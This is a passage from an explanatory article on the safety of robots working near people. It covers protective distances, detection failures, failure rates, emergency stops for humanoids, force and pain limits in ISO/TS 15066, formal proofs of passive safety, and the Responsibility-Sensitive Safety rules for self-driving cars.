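| Running, 4 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.60 m | 0.25 m | 1.85 m |
| Sprinting, 8 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 3.20 m | 0.25 m | 3.45 m |
| Close to the robot, 2.0 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.03 m | 0.38 m |

A robot set up for walkers therefore stops too late for a runner. Someone who crosses the 0.89-metre line at 4 m/s reaches the arm about 0.18 seconds later, while it is still moving at roughly 0.7 m/s. The reach allowance would help only if the runner's arms stayed down.

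Lunging causes a different problem, because a scanner mounted near the floor detects only a person's ankles. When a worker standing just outside the limit grabs for a part slipping from the gripper, their ankles stay where they are. The allowance for reach is meant for cases like this, but someone who trips and falls headlong reaches farther than an arm's length. Running, grabbing and tripping are ordinary behaviour that a designer can foresee.

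Slowing the robot is more practical than assuming a sprint and a full-length fall every time. Under that assumption, the robot would have to stop whenever anyone came within five or six metres, so in many workshops it would hardly ever run. In the last row of the table, where the robot is slowed, the distance falls to 0.38 metres, mainly because a slow arm stops sooner and leaves the person less time to move. However, each movement then takes four times as long.

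### Why detection is never certain

The formula works only if the system detects the person. Cameras, laser scanners and light beams all need a clear line to the body, and factories are full of things that block it. The dock coordinator killed by a driverless forklift in Washington State was bending or kneeling out of its sensor's view. Camera software trained on pictures of people standing and walking may also fail to recognise someone lying under a conveyor with only their legs showing.

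The surroundings make this worse. Hearl and colleagues list bad weather and lighting among the causes of robot injuries. In factories, reflections and dust can disrupt a humanoid's perception, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Homes are harder still. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit warns about children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects, as Koetsier reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026).

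A second sensor helps less if it tends to fail in the same conditions as the first. If each of two cameras misses one person in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both miss only one person in a million. But both cameras lose contrast when the lights fail, and a pillar may hide somebody from both, so the combined miss rate could be much closer to one in a thousand. Combining different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a pressure mat, avoids some of these shared weaknesses.

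#### Telling people from objects

A conventional laser scanner cannot tell a person from a trolley, so it stops the robot for both. Stopping for trolleys wastes time, but the scanner is safe because it doesn't have to recognise anybody. Learned vision systems save that time by recognising people, but if the software mistakes a person for a trolley, the robot carries on at full speed.

Bricher and Müller tested this approach on a screwdriving task with a KUKA arm and a depth camera. They compared four ways of finding people in the image, from drawing a box around the whole body to labelling individual body parts. The robot slowed according to which body part was nearest, and its working cycle was up to 15% shorter than with conventional safety equipment. They described the system as a feasibility study, not certified to protect workers, and noted that they had tested it with few people and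 on few tasks.

Some of its details show why certification would be hard. The camera sometimes produced false readings close to zero distance, so the software discarded every reading below a threshold. It would therefore also discard a true reading from a hand that close to the lens. Bricher and Müller measured the system's delay by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down, repeating this for 300 seconds with each algorithm. A safety rating requires the worst delay that can ever occur, including when hardware is failing, and five minutes of testing cannot reveal it. Each extra tenth of a second of delay lets a walking person cover another 16 centimetres.

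A manufacturer can measure how often its robot fails to detect a person, but no standard sets an acceptable rate. A study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that existing requirements for robots working alongside people are "not even close to defining a target success rate" for identifying nearby humans.

### Dangerous failures per hour

By contrast, the standards do set numbers for a safeguard's hardware. Engineers classify faults by their effect. If the wire to a gate switch breaks, a well-designed circuit stops the robot, and the company loses some production. If the switch's contacts weld together, the circuit signals that the gate is closed even when it is open. This is a *dangerous failure*, a fault that leaves a safeguard unable to protect people when they need it.

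Standards rate a safeguard by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. As IEEE explains, ISO 13849 sorts these probabilities into performance levels, and ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires level d for the typical functions that guard against the highest risks. Level d covers rates from one dangerous failure per million hours down to one per ten million.

At one dangerous failure per ten million hours, a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would have one every 2,500 years on average. A factory with a few dozen robots would probably never have one. But a million such robots would run four billion hours a year and have about 400 dangerous failures. At one failure per million hours, they would have about 4,000. A million robots is a realistic number, since OSHA quotes an industry estimate of more than two million in workplaces by the end of 2018.

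Not every dangerous failure injures someone. Hearl and colleagues draw robot accidents as a fault tree, a diagram in which an injury requires both a person in the work zone and a sudden movement of the robot. If one in every twenty failures endangered a person before anyone noticed the fault, the 400 failures would endanger 20 people a year.

Multiplying the two probabilities like this assumes they are independent, and often they are not. Technicians enter the cell because the robot is behaving strangely. Regular tests of the safeguard shorten the time a fault stays hidden, which reduces the danger but cannot eliminate it.

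Nobody can confirm rates this low by watching robots run. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails no more than once in ten million hours, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 7,500 robots running for a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from data on the individual parts, and use two independent channels so that one fault does not disable the safeguard.

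These ratings also leave out accidents in which nothing breaks. A camera in perfect working order may fail to detect a person behind a pallet. Suppose a vision system misses one approach in a million, and people approach the robot ten times an hour. The system then misses someone once every 100,000 hours, which is a hundred times the hardware's failure rate of one per ten million hours. IEEE recommends that robotics borrow from the car industry, which has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

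### When stopping is dangerous

All these safeguards work by stopping the robot, but a stationary robot can still harm a person it has already trapped. In the 1984 die-casting accident, cutting the power and locking the brakes would have stopped the robot from pressing, but the robot could still have held the operator against the pole.

To free a trapped person, the robot has to back away, or someone has to be able to release the brakes by hand. But an arm that reverses may hit a second person behind it, and an arm with its brakes released may drop. OSHA warns that a loss of hydraulic pressure can let an arm fall on a worker. Opening the gripper may likewise free a hand or drop a heavy casting on somebody's foot. The right action depends on where people are and what the robot is holding, and the signal that triggered the stop may not include either piece of information.

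Gill-Lakhowal (2026) writes in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. The article recommends that companies define approved ways to end each action, then test them by interrupting the robot at random moments. These tests could reveal, for example, that a robot interrupted while lowering a load leaves it hanging over a walkway.

#### Robots that have to balance

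A two-legged robot has the problem whenever it is standing. Its motors must keep correcting its balance, so it falls if it loses power. Locking the joints does not help much. IEEE advises engineers to assume that a humanoid frozen in position is unstable, although freezing is a conventional safe state for an arm bolted to the floor. A stop button that cuts the power could make the robot fall on the person who pressed it.

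IEEE sketched a scale of how robots might respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- At level 0, the power to everything cuts out at once.
- At level 1, brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- At level 2, the robot curls up to make itself smaller and cover its pinch points, whatever is around it.
- At level 3, it checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position, in some designs using reserve power in the joints.
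- At level 4, it always moves in such a way that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone nearby.

Level 4 comes closest to what the no-injury clause requires, but it depends on detecting everyone nearby at every moment. A robot between two people may have no safe direction to fall. Levels 2 and 3 need working motors throughout the manoeuvre, and the robot can hit someone while carrying it out, for example by throwing out an arm to keep its balance.

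The robot can also stop before a person is close enough for it to fall on them. IEEE gives the example of a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its direction of movement, which is roughly the area it could fall into. When someone approaches the zone, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stands almost still. If a robot 1.75 metres tall needs one second to do this, a person walking towards it covers 1.6 metres in that time. The robot would therefore have to react when the person was still about 3.4 metres away, without counting its own movement, and few warehouse aisles leave that much room.

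Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5, the latest humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and shortens any fall that follows. But the robot needs to detect the person in time and have power to kneel, so kneeling does not protect someone beside it if the power fails in the middle of a step.

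### Balancing robots outside the fence in late 2026

Agility unveiled the robot in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) described a humanoid designed to work close to people as a milestone for the industry. Koetsier reported in October that humanoids would be working outside safety cages within 18 months, and that Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X already had large advance orders. He added that the safety standards for such robots were far from ready.

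The main one is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to its proposal, existing standards left a gap because the one for driverless trucks excluded balancing robots and the one for industrial robots did not cover the risks of moving about. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which takes part in the working group. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation. The three-year timeline would mean a finished standard in 2028.

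Even then it will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. A planned second part will cover how companies install the robots. Robots in homes, shops and hospitals come under a different standard, ISO 13482 on service robots. In June 2026, ISO listed a revised version as a final draft awaiting approval. IEEE found that the 2014 edition called for designers to minimise the risk of overturning, but referred them to stability tests for wheelchairs, which do not step or balance.

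China has moved faster on other kinds of standards. Its experts led the first international standard for legged robots, which a state television report by 李 (2026), *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, announced in September. The standard measures performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles, though a robot that stumbles less is also less likely to fall on someone.

Six Chinese national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. An interview in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), gives the standards' recommended top speed near people as 0.5 m/s, about half the interview's figure for an adult's strolling pace. The limit makes a collision less severe, but a robot standing still can fall just as hard. The standards also require at least 95% accuracy when a robot extracts and combines information for its decisions. That figure doesn't measure how reliably a robot detects people,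 for which one error in twenty would be far too many.

Until the balancing standard exists, each manufacturer has to show that its robot is safe enough, and IEEE found no standard tests for the balance functions that safety depends on. A company can still keep its humanoids completely separate from people, but then they can't do most of the jobs it bought them for. If it lets them work closer to people than the protective distance, they will sometimes touch or fall against someone, and IEEE called the limits for harmless contact with a humanoid "completely unknown".

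## Limiting the force of contact

Designers who cannot keep people and robots apart can try to make contact harmless. A robot that is light and slow enough does not need to detect people, and it is as safe for a worker who has tripped or broken a rule as for one who followed it. The limits on weight and speed are hard to set because a knock that leaves no mark on a shoulder can break a bone in the face.

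### Crash tests with robots

In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) of DLR, the German Aerospace Center, used the car industry's methods to measure the injuries a robot arm might cause. They first tested DLR's own 14 kg arm, which was designed to work alongside people. At the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, the arm struck a standard car-crash dummy at up to 2 m/s. Every measure of injury to the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the green band, the best rating in Europe's car-safety colour code. The arm then struck a human volunteer, at up to 1.5 m/s on the head and 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, without causing any injuries.

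Three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg then hit a mock-up of the dummy's head. The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion, a score calculated from how sharply the head accelerates and for how long. The two heavier robots scored almost the same at the same speed, although one weighed ten times as much as the other. Even when the largest robot moved at its top speed of 3.7 m/s, the score corresponded to only a 3.6% chance of a serious head injury.

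A simple model explains why the extra weight made so little difference. It treats the robot and the head as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the give in skin and bone. The peak force is then

F = v × √(μk)

- v is the speed at which the two approach each other.
- k is the stiffness of the body part.
- μ is the reduced mass, which equals the two masses multiplied together and divided by their sum.

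The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, so with a very heavy robot it is almost equal to the mass of the head. The robot's mass here means its *effective mass*, the mass that resists at the point of contact, which was about 4 kg for the 14 kg arm and 1,870 kg for the largest robot. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that an effective mass of 17 kg produces 90% of the greatest possible force at a given speed. They compared a blow from an infinitely heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed. Increasing the speed raises the force without such a limit, and doubling the speed doubles the force.

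These results apply when a blunt surface hits a head that is free to move. They also concern serious injuries, because car engineers developed the Head Injury Criterion to separate life-threatening blows from survivable ones. When the researchers simulated fractures, using pessimistic assumptions, a heavy robot could break most of the facial and skull bones they studied at 0.5 to 1 m/s. The forehead withstood about 2 m/s. A robot that breaks someone's cheekbone violates the no-injury clause, even though the injury is rarely fatal.

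### Why faster detection does not soften a blow to the head

The DLR arm has sensors in its joints that detect a collision, so it can stop or go limp when it hits something. This did not reduce the injury measures in the head tests. The measures did not change even when the researchers gave the robot an almost perfect detector, an accelerometer at the point of impact, and had it respond within a millisecond. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues concluded that even perfectly fast detection could not reduce the injury measures for very rigid head impacts with an arm of this kind.

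A hard knock to the head lasts only about 4 to 10 milliseconds, which is too short for the motors to take the energy out of a moving arm. By the time the twisting force in the joints peaks, the contact with the head is nearly over. Making the joints springier did not help in simulation either. Soft padding does help, because it lowers the stiffness k and spreads the blow over a longer time. Protection therefore has to be in place before contact, as padding, low speed or low mass.

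Detection is more useful in slower contacts. The chest and arm give way more than the skull, which gives the robot time to react. In a test at 0.2 m/s, the robot without detection kept bending the dummy's neck after the first impact, while with detection the force on the neck dropped.

### When the person cannot move away

The die-casting operator in 1984 and the Volkswagen contractor in 2015 both died trapped between a robot and something solid. A trapped body cannot recoil, so the robot's full mass matters again. Haddadin and colleagues simulated a trapped upper jaw, which breaks at about 0.66 kilonewtons (kN), and gave figures for the chest in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. For both the jaw and the chest, the robot was moving at 2 m/s and braked as hard as it could after contact.

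| Robot's weight | Force on trapped upper jaw | Compression of trapped chest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1.2 kN | 14 mm |
| 54 kg | 2.2 kN | 31 mm |
| 235 kg | 5.1 kN | 66 mm |
| 2,350 kg | 23.6 kN | 228 mm |

All four robots would break the jaw. The largest would also crush the chest, an injury at the fatal end of the medical scale, although its blow to a free head had been rated low risk. The 14 kg arm left the jaw unbroken only when the researchers halved its speed to 1 m/s.

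A light robot can also crush someone slowly. When its arm is almost straight, a small effort at the elbow produces a very large force at the hand, much as a person can push harder with locked elbows. In a simulation of a trapped jaw, the DLR arm could break the bone even when it was more than 27 cm short of full stretch. Collision detection reduced this dangerous range to about the last 2 cm, because the force builds up slowly enough for the robot to respond.

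### A speed cap based on medical injury data

Most of these tests used blunt surfaces, but robots carry tools with edges and points. Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues (2013), in *Biomechanisch sichere Geschwindigkeitsregelung für die Mensch-Roboter Interaktion*, gave a robot a speed limit that depends on the shape it would hit someone with. They ran 276 drop tests on samples of pig belly, using a wedge, a ball of 5 mm radius and a ball of 12.5 mm radius, and varying the mass and speed. They then classified the damage to skin, muscle, nerves and blood vessels on a scale that surgeons use. Where the skin looked intact, they took samples to examine under a microscope.

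The researchers allowed no injury worse than a bruise that left the skin unbroken and would heal completely. For each contact shape, they drew a straight line relating the robot's effective mass to its highest permitted speed, then shifted the line to leave a margin below the results that caused damage. A heavier robot has to move more slowly, as does one that makes contact through a smaller ball.

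While the robot moves, its controller repeats the following steps:

1. It calculates the effective mass at several points on the tool, in the direction each surface faces.
2. It looks up the highest permitted speed for that mass and shape.
3. It compares this with the planned speed at each point.
4. If any point would move too fast, it slows the tool enough to satisfy the strictest limit.

The DLR arm was too light and slow to exceed the limits with this tool, so the researchers cut the limits to a fifth of their values to test the controller. They set the arm to move from side to side at 1.5 m/s, and it slowed down more when the small ball was in front than when the large one was.

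The limits come from tests on dead tissue, which does not tense, feel pain or bleed as a living body does. They cover only the abdomen, and the researchers had not tested the corners of the wedge. The controller also relies on a correct description of the tool. If a technician fits a sharper gripper and forgets to update the database, the robot will apply the wrong speed limit.

### Force and pressure limits for collaborative robots

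Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people without a fence between them, follow simpler limits. ISO/TS 15066 set these for each part of the body in 2016. According to Inmotion's *Collaborative Robot Safety Standards*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 made the contact limits part of the core standard. The limits may change again. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to evolve, and DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project listing from the German standards body, gives June 2025 as the start of work on new thresholds.

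DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the values that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. Some of them are:

| Body part | Force while trapped | Peak force in a brief knock | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no separate allowance | 75 N/mm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no separate allowance | 150 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 35 N/mm |
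| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm |

A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object, so 140 N is like 14 kg resting on the body. The robot must also stay within a pressure limit for each body part. On the breastbone, for example, the pressure limit is 120 N per square centimetre. A flat pad can press there with the full 140 N, but an edge touching only a quarter of a square centimetre can press with no more than 30 N.

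#### How volunteers' pain became a limit

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment described in DGUV's *Pain threshold map*. A machine pressed a plunger 14 mm square, with rounded edges, against 29 points on the bodies of about 100 volunteers. The force rose by 2 to 5 N each second until the volunteer pressed a button to report that the pressure had started to hurt.

For each point, the pressure limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications and mark the level below which even minor injuries should not occur.

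Later tests suggest that many of the limits are too high to prevent pain. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, used the same kind of machine to simulate trapping and added a swinging pendulum to simulate knocks. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they could not brace themselves. When a blunt pad pressed on the chest muscle, every recorded pain threshold was below 111 N, although the standard permits 140 N.

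Behrens and Pliske also wanted to cut the pressure limit for the chest muscle from 170 to 60 N per square centimetre, and for the palm from 260 to 70. Only 11 people took part in their trapping tests for pressure, whereas the Mainz figures come from a much larger sample. But a South Korean study had reached similar results. The two German laboratories also agreed much better on force than on pressure, which suggests that they measured or analysed pressure differently.

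#### Why the face has stricter rules

Limits differ between body parts because the density of pain-sensing nerves varies, and because some places have bone just under the skin while others have a thick layer of muscle. Even a small force can permanently damage the eyes or the thin bones of the face. DGUV therefore requires designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot stays away from the head, even under foreseeable misuse. If they cannot rule out contact with the head, they must minimise it and measure it against the limits, but the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. The doctors advising Behrens and Pliske would not allow tests on the neck muscles, for fear that a volunteer might lose consciousness, so the recommended limits there are estimates.

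### From a force limit to a speed limit

A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by rearranging the equation for peak force:

maximum speed = permitted force ÷ √(reduced mass × stiffness)

Suppose the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, including its load. A person's hand counts as 0.6 kg because it can swing away from the arm, and the chest counts as 40 kg because it moves with the trunk.

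| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted force in a brief knock | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Reduced mass | 0.57 kg | 8.0 kg |
| Maximum speed | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

The chest is softer than the hand, but a robot that might hit the chest has to move at less than half the speed because the impact does not push the chest away as easily. Doubling the robot's effective mass to 20 kg lowers the speed limit for the chest to 0.48 m/s and barely changes the limit for the hand.

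The result for the hand holds only if the hand is free to move. If it is lying on a table, it cannot move away, so the calculation uses the robot's full 10 kg. The maximum speed then falls to 280 ÷ √(10 × 75,000), or 0.32 m/s. The motors must also stop pushing before the steady force exceeds 140 N.

Since a calculation like this simplifies both bodies, DGUV wants companies to measure the contacts they expect. The robot hits a device that contains a spring as stiff as the body part and a sensor that records pressure. When choosing which contacts to test, designers are expected to assume that people will reach in by reflex, lean over to watch the work and grab at falling parts. The robot's monitoring of its own force and speed must meet performance level d, the same reliability level as many sensors that detect people, so it will occasionally fail too.

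### Where the limits fail

A knife can injure someone even when the robot stays within the force limit. Haddadin and colleagues cite tests in which a blade went through bare skin at an average of 76.5 N, about half the force that a robot may apply to a chest. The pressure limit does cover blades, but it is so strict that it makes the tool useless. A point with an area of one square millimetre could press on the breastbone with only 1.2 N. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. The robot may be harmless by itself, but the safety of the whole system depends on the person who chooses its tool.

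The contact limits do not cover heat, and a casting fresh from the machine can burn someone at even a light touch. Heavy loads add to the effective mass and can fall. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of robot.

Even at a permitted force, trapping is dangerous if the person stays trapped. DGUV therefore requires a way for people to free themselves, and wants designers to confine any trapping they cannot prevent to the hands and arms. A mild push can also injure someone indirectly, for example by making them fall from a ladder. Haddadin and colleagues left such secondary impacts to future research.

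The limits also fit some people better than others. Behrens and Pliske tested volunteers of working age whom doctors had screened for health problems. Even so, the volunteers' pain thresholds on the breastbone ranged from 10 N to 158 N. An older worker, or one who takes blood-thinning medicine, may bruise from a knock that a healthy volunteer would hardly notice. An employer can take a known worker's health into account, but not a visitor's.

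These protections make the robot slower. An arm that could move at 2 m/s takes about three times as long over each movement if it has to stay below 0.63 m/s. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 set an even lower limit of 0.25 m/s for robots that used its speed option. Haddadin and colleagues criticised that limit as unnecessarily restrictive. A company can recover some of the time by letting the robot speed up when nobody is near, but it then depends on detecting people again.

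### Pain as the definition of injury

Nobody can calculate a safe speed without first deciding what counts as injury. The DLR researchers used serious head injury as the threshold in some tests, broken bones in others and a bruise in the pig experiments. ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits roughly at the onset of pain. Researchers can measure this threshold in volunteers, who can report pain long before they suffer damage, whereas an ethics committee would not approve tests that break volunteers' bones.

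For most healthy people, a limit based on pain is stricter than one based on injury. The DLR arm hit a volunteer's head at 1.5 m/s without injuring them, but the standard's values for the forehead would limit that arm to about 0.24 m/s. The no-injury clause does not forbid pain that leaves no damage.

But some people feel pain at the limit the committee chose. Pain thresholds vary so much that few robots could do useful work under a limit low enough for the most sensitive person. Even a modest change to the standard, such as adopting the 110 N that Behrens and Pliske recommend for a knock on the breastbone, would require the 10 kg robot to slow from 0.63 to 0.25 m/s near people's chests.

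## What a mathematical proof of safety can guarantee

Crash tests and pain measurements cover only the situations that somebody tried. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. A rule containing the word "never" covers untested situations too, so engineers need a proof. They write equations for every way the robot and the people around it can move, then show that none of these movements leads to a collision. The proof holds for the equations, but it cannot show that they match the real world.

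### Inevitable collision states

A vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall cannot avoid hitting it by braking or steering. The example comes from *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, named this kind of situation an *inevitable collision state*, in which a robot will eventually hit something whatever it does next. To be safe, a robot has to stay out of all such states, which is much harder than not touching anything at the moment.

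*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) works out what this requires for a robot that moves along a line. If the robot travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it needs v²/2a to stop. At 2 m/s, braking at 2 m/s², that is 1 metre, so the robot cannot avoid a wall closer than that. If an obstacle is coming towards the robot at a steady speed u, the robot has to stop and then reverse until it is retreating as fast as the obstacle advances, which needs a gap of (v + u)²/2a. For an obstacle approaching at 1 m/s, the gap is 2.25 metres. The robot also has to look ahead without any time limit, because a collision may happen just after whatever limit the designer picks.

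Fraichard then looked at four robot museum guides, Rhino, Minerva, Robox and Rackham. They had spent long periods in crowds without noticeable collision problems, even though their software treated a walking person as a stationary object. Fraichard conjectured that there were no collisions only because visitors took care to avoid the robots, and that the robots might have hit people in a crowd of blind visitors.

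### Why nobody can prove "never" among people who move freely

To stay out of inevitable collision states, a robot would need to know where everyone nearby will be from now on. Since nobody can know this, a cautious designer has to allow for every movement a person might make. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) represents each person as a disc that grows at the person's top speed. Someone in the middle of a room ten metres square who can move at 2 m/s could be anywhere in it after about 3.5 seconds. After that, no spot in the room is certain to be free, so the robot has no path that is certain to stay safe. The robot also has to assume that someone could be at any point along the edge of its sensors' view, because a person may be standing just beyond it.

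If people can move at any speed, the disc fills the room at once. Only a robot that never moves is then certain not to drive into anyone, and people can still walk into it.

Some earlier proofs avoided the problem with assumptions that rarely hold. Bouraine and colleagues mention one proof that requires the robot to be several times faster than anything around it, and another that requires obstacles to first appear beyond a certain distance. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* achieved safety without a time limit in two special cases, but concluded that such safety is impossible in general.

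Another response is to accept some risk. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that a robot in a crowd has to stop and wait too often if it avoids every inevitable collision state. They instead estimated the probability of a collision and let the robot go ahead when it was acceptably low. Fraichard replied in an article for *ERCIM News*, proposing the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing" and arguing that a low probability is not a guarantee.

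### Passive safety

The lesser guarantee Fraichard meant is *passive safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. The discs then need to grow only until the robot stops. For a robot that stops in 0.4 seconds, a walking person's disc grows to a radius of 0.64 metres, which leaves most of the room free.

Bouraine and colleagues built a navigation program on this idea and proved that it works. The robot starts at rest, and the program repeats these steps many times a second:

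1. It lists several commands that the robot could carry out next.
2. For each one, it checks that the robot would touch none of the growing discs while carrying it out, and could still brake to a halt afterwards without touching any.
3. It chooses among the commands that pass.
4. If no new command passes, it follows the braking plan that it checked in the previous round.

Because the robot always has a checked braking plan available, it never moves without a way to stop. If everything that moved in a building followed the same procedure, there would be no collisions.

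#### How fast a passively safe robot can go

Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety for a broad class of mobile robots with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about moving machines. Their proof lets the robot speed up only when its distance from the nearest person is greater than

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1) × (Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

- v is the robot's speed.
- b is how hard it can brake.
- A is how hard it can accelerate.
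- V is the fastest the person could move.
- ε is the longest time between two decisions by the robot's controller.

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the person could move toward the robot while it brakes. The third covers the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for one full interval before braking.

Mitsch and colleagues applied the formula to a robot passing through a doorway with an obstacle 25 cm away. Their robot accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. The first two rows below are their results, and the other two follow from the same formula.

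| Fastest the obstacle could move | Robot's highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| It cannot move | 0.61 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s, a walk | 0.05 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s, a jog | 0 |

A robot that has to allow for joggers therefore cannot go through the door while anyone stands beside it. The distance the formula requires grows without limit as V does, so if V is large enough, the robot cannot move at all in any building. Mitsch and colleagues note that a controller that never moves is trivially safe, so they also proved that their robots could reach a goal. These proofs needed assumptions about other people too. To show that a robot can get across an intersection, they had to assume that anyone crossing its path keeps moving at some minimum speed, since a person who stood there forever would block it.

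#### Stopping in someone's way

A passively safe robot can still stop abruptly in front of a cyclist. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger guarantee, *passive friendly safety*, under which the robot leaves other people enough room to stop as well. This adds Vτ + V²/2b′ to the distance, where τ is the person's reaction time and b′ is how hard the person can brake. For someone walking at 1.6 m/s who reacts in half a second and slows at 2 m/s², the extra distance is 1.44 metres. The stronger guarantee protects attentive people better, but someone looking at a phone may take much longer than half a second to react, and the extra distance may then be too short.

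Mitsch and colleagues suggest checking the assumptions while the robot runs. A monitor compares the sensor readings with the model and stops the robot when they don't match, for example when a person moves faster than V. But the robot begins to stop only after the assumption has failed, and by then the person may already be too close.

#### Robot arms

The discs are a simple example of *reachability analysis*, which means computing every position that something could occupy within a given time. An arm is harder to analyse than a wheeled robot, because a small turn of the shoulder sweeps the hand through a long arc. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes a method that computes the reachable space of each joint in advance, then combines those spaces while the arm is working. *Real-Time Sampling-Based Safe Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators in Dynamic Environments* (2025) presents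 a method that adjusts the arm's speed so that it can always stop before contact, provided that nothing around it exceeds a known speed. Like passive safety, this second method permits contact once the arm is still.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars cannot rely on passive safety, because a car that stops on a motorway is itself a danger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a different guarantee for traffic, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

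"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a mathematical proof of safety because test driving, like watching robots run, cannot confirm very low accident rates. It assumes society would expect at most one fatal accident per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Confirming that rate by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, repeated after every software change.

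But they also argued that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway may have other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle has nowhere to go. The only way to rule this out beforehand is to leave the car parked.

So they replaced the goal of never being in an accident with the goal of never causing one. They took the idea from the duty of care in law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turned it into five rules:

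1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The fifth rule requires a car to brake or swerve if that would help, even when the other person is in the wrong. It does not guarantee that this will prevent a collision.

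#### The following distance

For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the front car will brake.

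If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming it is accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the required gap because the front car keeps moving forward as it brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at no less than 5 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds, reaching 21 m/s, and another 21²/10 = 44.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 20²/16 = 25 metres while braking. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres, or about a second and a half of driving at 20 m/s.

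The proof that this is enough goes through the journey step by step. While the gap is at least d, the cars are not touching. When the gap falls below d, the rear car has to respond as the formula assumes, and d is defined to be large enough for that response to prevent contact. The rear car then either regains a safe gap or stops, and the same reasoning applies again. If several cars are nearby, the rear car works out the response to each one and follows the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with a machine-checked proof for cars driving one behind the other.

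Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the argument to lane changes, junctions and obstructed views, and showed that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

#### The choice of limits

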